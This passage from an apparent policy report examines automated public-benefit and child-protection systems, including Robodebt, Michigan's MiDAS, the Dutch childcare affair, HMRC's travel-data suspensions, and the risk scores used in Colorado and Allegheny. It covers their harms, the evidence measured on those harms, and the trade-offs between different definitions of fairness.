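In 2015 the minister for social services put forward a budget measure to recover more of these supposed overpayments, going back to 2010–11. The measure, now known as Robodebt, came from the Department of Human Services, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Staff ran the first stage by hand. From 2016, software sent the client a letter asking them to explain the difference on a website. If the client didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier,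 the software recalculated the benefit by *income averaging*, which meant spreading the yearly income evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. The client then received a debt notice, and the government used private debt collectors and seized tax refunds to get the money.

For example, a client might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and live on benefit for the other 13 with no earnings. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. On an income of A$1,000, she would be due only A$150. The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$450 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

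Now compare her with a client who earned the same A$26,000 while claiming the benefit and hid it.

| | Honest client | Dishonest client |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in 13 fortnights on benefit | Nothing | A$2,000 each |
| Earnings in 13 fortnights off benefit | A$2,000 each | Nothing |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 a fortnight | A$1,000 a fortnight |
| Debt by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| True debt | Nothing | A$7,800 |

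Averaging gives both clients the same debt, which is wrong in both cases, because the yearly total doesn't show when they earned the money. Averaging works for someone with steady pay, but benefit clients often move in and out of work. An expert report for the inquiry, described in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, found that three-quarters of those affected had received Newstart, for unemployed people, or Youth Allowance, for young people. Between 20% and 40% of the people on those payments had earnings at the same time.

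The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). Some reports say it recovered A$1.76 billion, but that is close to the total it demanded. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, a figure that probably includes people who never paid.

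The inquiry heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

### Rulings that changed nothing

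Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average was not proof of a debt and that the client did not have to show that no debt existed. He decided several more cases the same way.

The department did not appeal. If it had, a higher tier of the tribunal would have considered the question in a public decision. First-tier decisions were private, so the department could cancel one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that numerous first-tier decisions rejected the method while the scheme continued. This is a serious problem for review on request, because the department kept sending letters to other clients even though the clients who appealed won and the reviewers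 were independent and right about the law.

Other safeguards failed as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters and the website in 2017 but did not say averaging was unlawful. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the inquiry made damning comments about the offices of the Ombudsman and the federal information commissioner. Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

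The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a client with legal aid lawyers, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the department could not keep the result private. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful, and the court made orders to that effect.

Redress took much longer. In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop demands for A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World. The compensation comes to A$280 each when shared among 400,000 people. The clients' lawyers appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement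 approved* (2026). The government plans to exempt these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The class actions have brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion. That is over three times what the scheme collected, although the total includes refunds of that money.

### Michigan's fraud findings

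Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a very similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared clients' weekly claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. MiDAS spread those wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, including the eight weeks on benefit.

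The consequences were harsher than in Australia because the software turned the discrepancy into a finding of fraud. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a missing reply as proof. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It had cut about a third of its staff when it introduced the system, as Robert Charette recounts in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018).

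The state later reviewed the findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. These are among the few figures that compare full and partial automation in the same programme. They suggest that staff involvement reduced errors, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and an error rate of 44% is still very bad.

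Lawyers for accused clients sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without staff involvement that year. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed clients to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and older people to wash, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016 a nurse visited each client and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of care they should get. After that, the nurse still visited, but she entered the client's answers into software that was supposed to measure need. Its formula used about 60 symptoms and conditions to sort each person into a category with a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not change.

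An algorithm cut the care allocated to Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) reports that her nurse could not tell her why. Other clients received more hours than before. But a small difference in a few assessment answers could move someone to another category and reduce their care by several hours a day.

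The state's lawyers and officials had trouble explaining the formula too. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented clients, found out through litigation that the supplier's code left out diabetes and mishandled cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few, and they could not have discovered it from their decision letters.

People had already gone without care by May 2018, when a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the formula because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The state moved to a different method the following year.

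### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, officials reclaimed the entire allowance. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 and the allowance covered €10,000. If the parents could document only €1,900 of their €2,000 share, they had to repay all €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, they might have had to repay about €100.

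Officials also suspected whole groups of fraud. When they distrusted a childcare agency, they could stop payments to every parent who used it and ask each one for proof. Parents labelled as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence couldn't get an ordinary repayment plan, and many lost savings, jobs or homes.

The software was more sophisticated than Michigan's but played a smaller part. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases gave applications a risk score, and an official checked the highest-scoring ones. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

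In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same group that year, but neither warning led to prompt redress. Parents who appealed usually lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

Journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and each is due at least €30,000.

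### Britain's travel-data suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but a parent could claim for a newborn and not hear from HMRC again until the child turned 16. HMRC therefore asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for claimants whose travel records suggested they had left the country. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the government's independent auditor, explains what happened.

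The travel data recorded passengers' plans before a flight, so someone who cancelled at the last minute appeared to have left. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish residency on their own. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked whether the claimant was still on a British payroll and, if so, left the claim alone.

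Before the first full rollout in August 2025, HMRC found that the experienced staff were not available and used temporary workers instead. At a workshop, operational staff decided that the payroll check was too difficult for the temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC also received five years of possible absences instead of the one year it had planned for. It stopped each claimant's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries got a 14-page form with 73 questions.

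| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527, before any suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

The most recent official figures are in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). By 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the 23,800 claimants as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases open. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) gives a higher figure from January, 17,048 wrongly stopped claims. HMRC withdrew that figure in March after finding that it included cases HMRC had never opened, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit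 compliance exercise* (2026).

Even the corrected figures are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and the number it classed as ineligible rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after the deadlines had passed. It probably made many of those findings because people had not replied. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14% of such findings on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. HMRC may also have classed some ineligible people as eligible, because it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

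The missing payroll check would have spared 5,327 (38%) of the roughly 14,200 claimants whom HMRC had cleared by April. The other 62% lost their payments because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that gave one reason for this: suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility".

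HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. Its staff suspended all 23,794 claims by hand. Each suspension therefore had a human in the loop, but that person no longer had the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a mistake.

Journalists at The Detail and the Guardian exposed the suspensions in October 2025, beginning with families in Northern Ireland who had flown home through Dublin. Only 744 of the 14,400 eligible claimants affected were in Northern Ireland. HMRC recognised in mid-October, when calls increased, that something was wrong, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. Total complaints about child benefit had not risen, so a manager relying on them would not have noticed the problem.

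HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It apologised, backdated the payments and had completed 76% of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November. At current rates, a family with two children would have lost about £270 over six weeks before getting it back. By April 2026, 51 people had received a total of £3,200 in compensation for financial loss or distress, an average of about £63 each.

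The exercise restarted in March 2026 with the payroll check restored, and people now have a month to reply before HMRC stops any money. Almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July were ineligible, so about half the matches are still wrong. However, people who are wrongly matched now have to answer a letter rather than lose their payments.

### South Africa's relief grant

The Social Relief of Distress grant, which South Africa introduced during the Covid pandemic, pays R370 a month to adults with less than R625 a month from other sources. People can apply only online. The social security agency checks applicants against government databases and looks at their bank accounts every month, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*.

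These simple checks can count financial help as income. If a woman's brother sends her R700 for a funeral, she is over the income threshold for that month even if the money goes straight to the undertaker. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Where social and economic justice meet* also criticises the use of outdated databases.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court. In January 2025 the Gauteng High Court (2025) declared one of the regulations unconstitutional and held that failing to pay approved applicants was unlawful. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that Judge Leonard Twala also found the online-only system irrational and the bank checks unlawful. He concluded that the barriers had an "ulterior purpose" and that the department had stayed within its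 budget by keeping deserving people out.

About nine million people have approval for the grant. The treasury says the judgment assumes that the state should budget for around 18 million people, not the 8 to 10 million it currently plans for (allAfrica, *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*). If 18 million are entitled, take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, is about half. The institute says that 10% to 15% of approved people go unpaid each month (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026), which would be roughly a million people.

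The state appealed, and argues that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Paying R370 a month to 18 million people would cost about R80 billion a year, so the higher figure presumably also reflects the court's order to raise the grant and the threshold over time. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The government has not implemented the ruling, so clients have had no redress from it so far.

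### Causes

The six cases share several causes, but none of the causes appears clearly in all of them.

| Case | Unlawful rule | Bad or misused data | Client had to disprove the case | Staff removed | Warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yearly income, averaged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan | Clients claimed so; the state settled | Quarterly wages, averaged | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
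| Arkansas | Adopted unlawfully | Errors in the code | Partly | Nurses lost their discretion | Unclear |
| Netherlands | Courts upheld it until 2019 | Nationality as a risk factor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Britain | No court has ruled | Travel plans, not journeys | Yes | Experienced staff replaced | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes, under appeal | Outdated databases | Partly | No counter for applications | Unclear |

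In four of the cases, much of the harm came from placing the *burden of proof*, the duty to establish a disputed fact, on the client. Suppose a data match is wrong for 600 of 1,000 clients, and one in ten of those 600 won't answer a letter. If the department stops the money first, 600 entitled people lose it. If it writes first and stops paying only those who don't reply, 60 do, even though the data are just as bad. HMRC has now made roughly this change.

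It doesn't help the 60, though. A department with its own payroll records can check them before writing to anybody. In Australia, officers had been able to ask the employer.

Only the Dutch case clearly involved machine learning. The model was used to choose whom to check, and the ruinous demands came from a repayment rule that officials applied. Robodebt and MiDAS divided one number by another, Arkansas used a fixed formula, and Britain and South Africa compared records. A law that covered only systems that learn from data would have excluded most of these. Canada's directive would probably have covered Robodebt, because the directive includes matching data from several sources to assess a client, but a department could have tried to argue that dividing by 26 was merely a calculation.

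### Policy or automation

Defenders of automation can argue that these were policy failures, in which a legislature or minister chose a harsh or unlawful rule and the software applied it. If so, restricting the software would not remove the cause.

The Dutch affair supports this objection best. Officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing rule, and it would have ruined families even if the tax authority had selected files by hand. Britain had a similar scandal with very little automation. In the Windrush affair, which became public in 2018, Home Office officials demanded proof of residence from people who had lived in the country lawfully for decades, and some lost jobs, homes or medical treatment because they couldn't supply it.

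The objection is weakest for Arkansas, where people with diabetes got less care because a programmer left the condition out of the program, not because anyone had decided they should. Nurses who would have noticed the error could no longer act on it. In Michigan, the state had good reason to look for fraud, but the error rate was nearly twice as high in cases handled without staff.

Robodebt is harder to classify, because averaging was unlawful whether staff or software did it, and staff had averaged incomes by hand in the first stage. But officers had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its peak the software sent about that many letters a week. At two hours per case, officers would have needed 40,000 hours a week, or more than 1,000 full-time staff. The minister could not have promised the same savings while paying them. Similarly, checking nine million bank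 accounts every month in South Africa would take about 10,000 full-time officers if each check took ten minutes. If the government had needed to hire them, it might have decided that the checks were not worth it.

The objection is often right about where the error came from, but it underestimates what automation adds. A bad policy that is expensive to administer usually stays small. Automation can remove that limit, along with the officers who would have heard the same complaint twenty times in a week. A ban on full automation would not necessarily have prevented all six failures, since British and Dutch officials took the decisive steps themselves. A duty to prove a debt before collecting it would have stopped Robodebt and most of Michigan's findings, whether or not a computer did the calculations.

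These cases don't show how often automation fails, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Systems that pay the right people on time attract little attention. New Zealand's automatic energy payment, for example, has had far less than these cases. Software errors may also be easier to notice than officers' errors, because they tend to share a cause that a journalist can find. If so, a list of scandals would contain too many automated systems even if officers did just as much harm.

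The known cases could also understate how often automation fails. Britain's suspensions came to light within three months partly because parents in Northern Ireland recognised their own flights in the letters. People who never applied for the South African grant because they have no internet access received no letter. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to take all the programmes that governments have automated, including those nobody complained about, and measure what happened to clients before and after automation.

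## Measured effects on access, outcomes and equal treatment

Several studies have each measured how automation affected clients in a single programme. The best compare clients whose cases went through an automated process with similar clients whose cases did not. The effects they found range from a one-quarter drop in the number of people enrolled in cash welfare to a reduction in the number of injured children.

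### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In December 2006 Indiana hired IBM to modernise its welfare offices. Until then, each family had a caseworker at the county office who guided them through the paperwork. IBM replaced office visits with a website and call centres, where staff took tasks from a computerised queue and clients reached a different person each time they rang. State officials still made the final decision on eligibility, so the system was only partly automated.

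The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. It worked so badly that the state halted the expansion, which left researchers with two groups of counties to compare. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records of nearly 3 million clients to follow enrolment in both groups for up to six years. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in the automated counties with the change in the others over the same period. The comparison is needed because a recession was pushing enrolment up everywhere. For example, if food assistance enrolment grew by 20% in the counties that kept their caseworkers and by only 2% in the automated ones, the automated counties would have 15% fewer clients than expected, even though their enrolment had grown.

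The study covers three programmes: food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance for families with children (TANF) and medical cover (Medicaid).

| | Food | Cash | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often clients must prove eligibility again | Every 6 to 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| Clients enrolled after one year, compared with other counties | 15% fewer | 24% fewer | 4% fewer |
| Average over three years | 10.1% fewer | 19.0% fewer | 2.8% fewer |
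| Extra clients leaving each month, per 10,000 | 74 | 105 | 4 (not statistically significant) |
| Six years after the rollout | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) | No difference | 2% fewer |

The food and cash results are fairly secure, because enrolment had moved in parallel in the two groups of counties for many years before the rollout and diverged as soon as each set of counties switched over. The Medicaid result is weaker. Counties switched to IBM's system region by region, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for other shocks shared by neighbouring counties, the short-run fall in Medicaid enrolment was no longer statistically significant.

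The researchers looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over three years, cash enrolment in this group fell by 11.5%, food enrolment by 4.2% and medical enrolment by almost nothing. Because the same people kept one benefit and lost another, the main cause must have been the programmes' rules, especially how often each one required clients to resubmit documents. The larger fall in cash enrolment can't be explained simply by cash clients being the poorest and least able to deal with a call centre.

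Resending documents had become risky because the number waiting to be processed had grown from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document was enough for a refusal. Staff often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not specify the mistake.

People who left food assistance in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and their disability rate was 5.1% higher. New entrants were also poorer, which suggests that the hassle mainly deterred better-off applicants at the start and removed needier clients at renewal. The average client's income would not have revealed the removal of needier clients, because the remaining clients were slightly poorer on average than before, which could have been mistaken for better targeting.

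Enrolment is an imperfect measure of wrongful refusals, because some of the missing clients may not have been entitled to anything, and the study can't identify them. But clients with low incomes and disabilities are the most likely to qualify, so ineligible people probably don't account for most of the fall. A more serious limit is that Indiana changed several things at once. It removed the personal caseworker, moved about 1,500 state employees to a contractor and centralised the files. The study measures the combined effect of these changes, and a state that bought similar software but kept its caseworkers might have done much better.

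### Enrolment that needs no reply

Massachusetts instead used automation to enrol people in health insurance. For a time, the state chose a plan for people who qualified for free, subsidised insurance but had not chosen one themselves. *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner, 2025) found that enrolment fell by 33% when the state stopped, which means that choosing plans for people had raised it by about half. Those who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

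The state later applied the same idea to people who were already insured. When someone on a low income stopped paying their premium, it moved them to a free plan instead of cancelling their cover. In *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?* (2021), Adrianna McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner found that the policy switched 14% of consumers a year, who would otherwise have lost their insurance at least temporarily.

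The important difference is that when a client did not respond, Indiana's process stopped payments, while Massachusetts's continued them. Both processes were largely mechanical, so automation reduced take-up in Indiana and raised it in Massachusetts.

The Massachusetts approach is easier to adopt when, as there, the state has already established that people qualify and the default costs them nothing. A housing department could renew Marta's supplement automatically if her employer reported her wages every month, but it could not as easily check whether a new applicant had looked for a cheaper flat. Automatic renewal also produces some wrongful awards, for instance to people who have moved away or found other cover, and neither Massachusetts study shows how many a housing department should expect.

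### Two experiments with child-protection scores

Enrolment figures show who received a benefit but not whether clients were better off, which is harder to measure and usually takes years to establish. The strongest evidence that a risk score can improve outcomes comes from a county in Colorado.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers there discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. They investigate about 30% of them. From November 2020 to March 2022, software also gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the estimated chance of entering foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the household's past contact with the child-protection agency. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, randomly assigned households to have their scores shown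 to the teams or hidden. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children.

The researchers then obtained hospital records from the whole state. This was a good choice because the agency's own records depend partly on the decisions under study. If nobody investigates a family, the agency has no confirmed maltreatment on record for it. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit often associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm.

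Children whose teams could see the score did slightly better on the index, by 0.05 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to almost zero, so the effect is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. Taken alone, that result is not significant (*p* = 0.068) and is compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

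Caution is also needed because Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the formula for combining them into an index. Most of their alternative formulas give similar results, though a simple count of visits gives a weaker one (*p* = 0.10). The most dramatic finding, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, was not in the registered plan either. However, all six kinds of visit became less common, which would be fairly unlikely if the score had no effect.

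Seeing the score changed which families the teams investigated, but not the overall investigation rate. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before an experiment, lists that rate among the trial's main outcomes. Families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the score, so the teams were not simply obeying it. Teams that saw the score investigated more of the children who later went to hospital with injuries and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Their meeting notes suggest this was because the score condensed the family's history into one number, so they spent more of the discussion on who lived in the home and what had changed. How often staff agreed with the tool would therefore have been a poor measure of its usefulness.

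The experiment had no group in which the software decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate from their data that teams given the score did better than the software would have done alone. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the experiment's results because it depends on assumptions about families nobody investigated.

The second trial took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and made little difference for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

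Both trials found improvements, but apparently for different reasons. Supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores, while teams in Colorado used the score to turn their attention to other things. The outcome measures also differ in reliability, because a later report to the agency is a weaker sign of harm than a hospital visit. A child may have fewer later reports simply because the county has moved them to foster care. Placement is also a severe outcome for the parents. Whether the additional placements were justified depends on how those children would have fared at home, which nobody observed.

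### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Opponents of child-protection scores often expect them to lead to harsher treatment of Black families, because the scores are based on records of decisions that were already unequal. Allegheny County's tool is the most studied on this point. The department that runs it says one aim was to make call workers use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

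*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan 2026) uses data from 2010 to 2020 to compare neglect reports before and after the launch of a risk-scoring tool in August 2016. Before the launch, a report about a Black child was 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than one about a White child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among children with the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch, and the tool reduced it by 3.1 points.

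The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about half. To check for other causes, the researchers used reports of abuse as a comparison group, because the county must always investigate these and the score therefore could not affect them. With this comparison, the gap still fell by 1.7 points, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

Most of the change occurred among families with the highest scores, for whom the screen recommends an investigation by default. Call workers seem to have used their own judgement less in those cases, and the workers with the widest racial gaps in their decisions became more like their colleagues. Across all cases, the racial gap dropped sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but it stayed smaller among the families with the highest scores.

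Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool for the county, so they have an interest in the result. An earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), examined accuracy, workload and disparities. According to Grimon and Mills's summary, it found that racial disparities fell but that the effects on children's welfare were less clear.

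Chouldechova and colleagues (2022), by contrast, returned to the period when a fault produced wrong scores and found that the tool had not affected disparities compared with the years before it. Sample size might explain the conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the same fault had 11,802 reports, a sample small enough that it could easily miss a change of three points, while Rittenhouse and colleagues had about 80,000. The length of the study period does not obviously explain the conflict, since Rittenhouse and colleagues found the sharpest fall in the first year.

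Another dispute is about what the software would do by itself. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues calculated that following the score mechanically would have produced a racial gap of 20 percentage points in investigations, compared with 9 points for the workers who used it. Chouldechova and colleagues also found much smaller disparities when people used the tool than with the algorithm alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never intended to run it without people. They describe the county's policy fairly, but a government considering full automation needs that comparison.

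These findings are compatible. A score can be more unequal than workers' own decisions and still make their decisions more equal, for example by changing those of the few workers who differed most from everyone else.

A narrower racial gap in investigations could still harm children if workers achieved it by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating White families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of apparent mistake.

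| Per 1,000 neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but the child entered foster care within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, but nobody confirmed any allegation | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Unconfirmed investigations and missed children both fell for both groups, which is the most encouraging result in the study. The gap between the groups in unconfirmed investigations shrank from 31 per 1,000 to 24, but the gap in missed children was almost unchanged, at 15.2 before and 15.3 after. Black children went from being twice as likely to be missed to 2.3 times as likely. Whether the tool made the county fairer therefore depends on which of the two errors one considers more important.

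In Colorado, the evidence on race is much more limited. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black. Among children with low scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a far higher rate than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Harm to disadvantaged children appeared to fall by more than harm to others, but those differences are not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant combined result, but the February 2026 version withdraws it because it came from an error in how the statistical software handled the data. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial gaps.

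### Equal errors or equal selection

Part of the argument over Allegheny comes from a mathematical conflict between two definitions of fairness. People may call a system fair because it selects the same share of each group, or because it makes mistakes at the same rate in each group. A system usually can't meet both definitions unless the outcome it predicts is equally common in each group.

Suppose a department wants to review benefit claims that contain a payment error. Groups X and Y have 1,000 claims each, of which 200 are wrong in X and 100 in Y. In both groups, software finds 60% of the wrong claims and mistakenly selects 10% of the correct ones, so its error rates are equal. It selects 200 claims from X (120 wrong and 80 correct) and 150 from Y (60 wrong and 90 correct), so a client in X is a third more likely to face a review than a client in Y.

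Someone now objects that X is under more scrutiny, so the department adjusts the software to select 175 claims from each group. We assume the mix of right and wrong claims among those selected stays the same.

| | X, equal errors | Y, equal errors | X, equal selection | Y, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims selected | 200 | 150 | 175 | 175 |
| Wrong claims found | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 105 of 200 (53%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
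| Correct claims selected | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 70 of 800 (9%) | 105 of 900 (12%) |

The two groups now face the same number of reviews, but a client in Y who has done nothing wrong is more likely to face one than such a client in X. If *p* is the share of a group's claims that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong claims that the software finds and *f* the share of correct claims that it selects, then

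selection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If *c* and *f* are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by the difference in *p* times (*c* − *f*), which here is 0.1 × 0.5, or five percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of wrong claims or the software is no better than chance.

The earlier example of districts A and B used a different pair of measures, so a department can satisfy one test of fairness and fail two others. Programmers cannot settle which test should count. Equal error rates seem more important where selection harms innocent people, for example by stopping their payments. The case for equal selection rates is stronger where nobody trusts the record of whose claims were wrong, for instance because inspectors used to examine X's claims more closely.

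### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system. Its welfare department wanted software to select social assistance applications for closer review, hoping to prevent fraud without the discrimination of the childcare benefits affair. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the Smart Check model was trained on past applications, used 15 pieces of information and flagged applications for an employee to check. The city left out characteristics such as nationality and tested the model for bias before using it.

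In its first tests, Amsterdam's welfare model unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a technology speaker's newsletter. Leaving out nationality had not prevented the bias against migrants, presumably because other facts in a file correlate with nationality. The city responded by reweighting the data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model was trained.

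A common form of reweighting is meant to remove any link between group and result from the training data. Suppose officials had investigated 500 migrants and 500 Dutch nationals, and recorded a problem for 300 of the migrants and 200 of the Dutch. If there were no link, each group would have 250 people with a problem. Each migrant with a problem therefore counts as 250/300, or 0.83 of a case, and each migrant without one as 250/200, or 1.25. These two weights are swapped for the Dutch. The model is then trained on weighted data in which half of each group had a problem.

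The corrected model seemed good enough to pilot on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint press investigation, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. According to the newsletter, the bias reversed, and the model treated the groups it had previously favoured unfairly. The newsletter is a secondary account, but it agrees with the summary about the bias against women.

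Reweighting can only balance the cases the city already has. New applicants may differ from them, and if the link between nationality and problems is weaker among new applicants, reweighting overcorrects. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model treats groups equally. If a pilot wrongly selects 30 of 300 women and 20 of 300 men, the gap is 3.3 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 4.4 points. A city that demands equal treatment for men and women, every nationality and every age group would probably see an apparent failure somewhere by chance, even if the model treated all groups equally.

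MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. It did not find many more problem applications than caseworkers did, so the city had little gain in accuracy to weigh against the bias.

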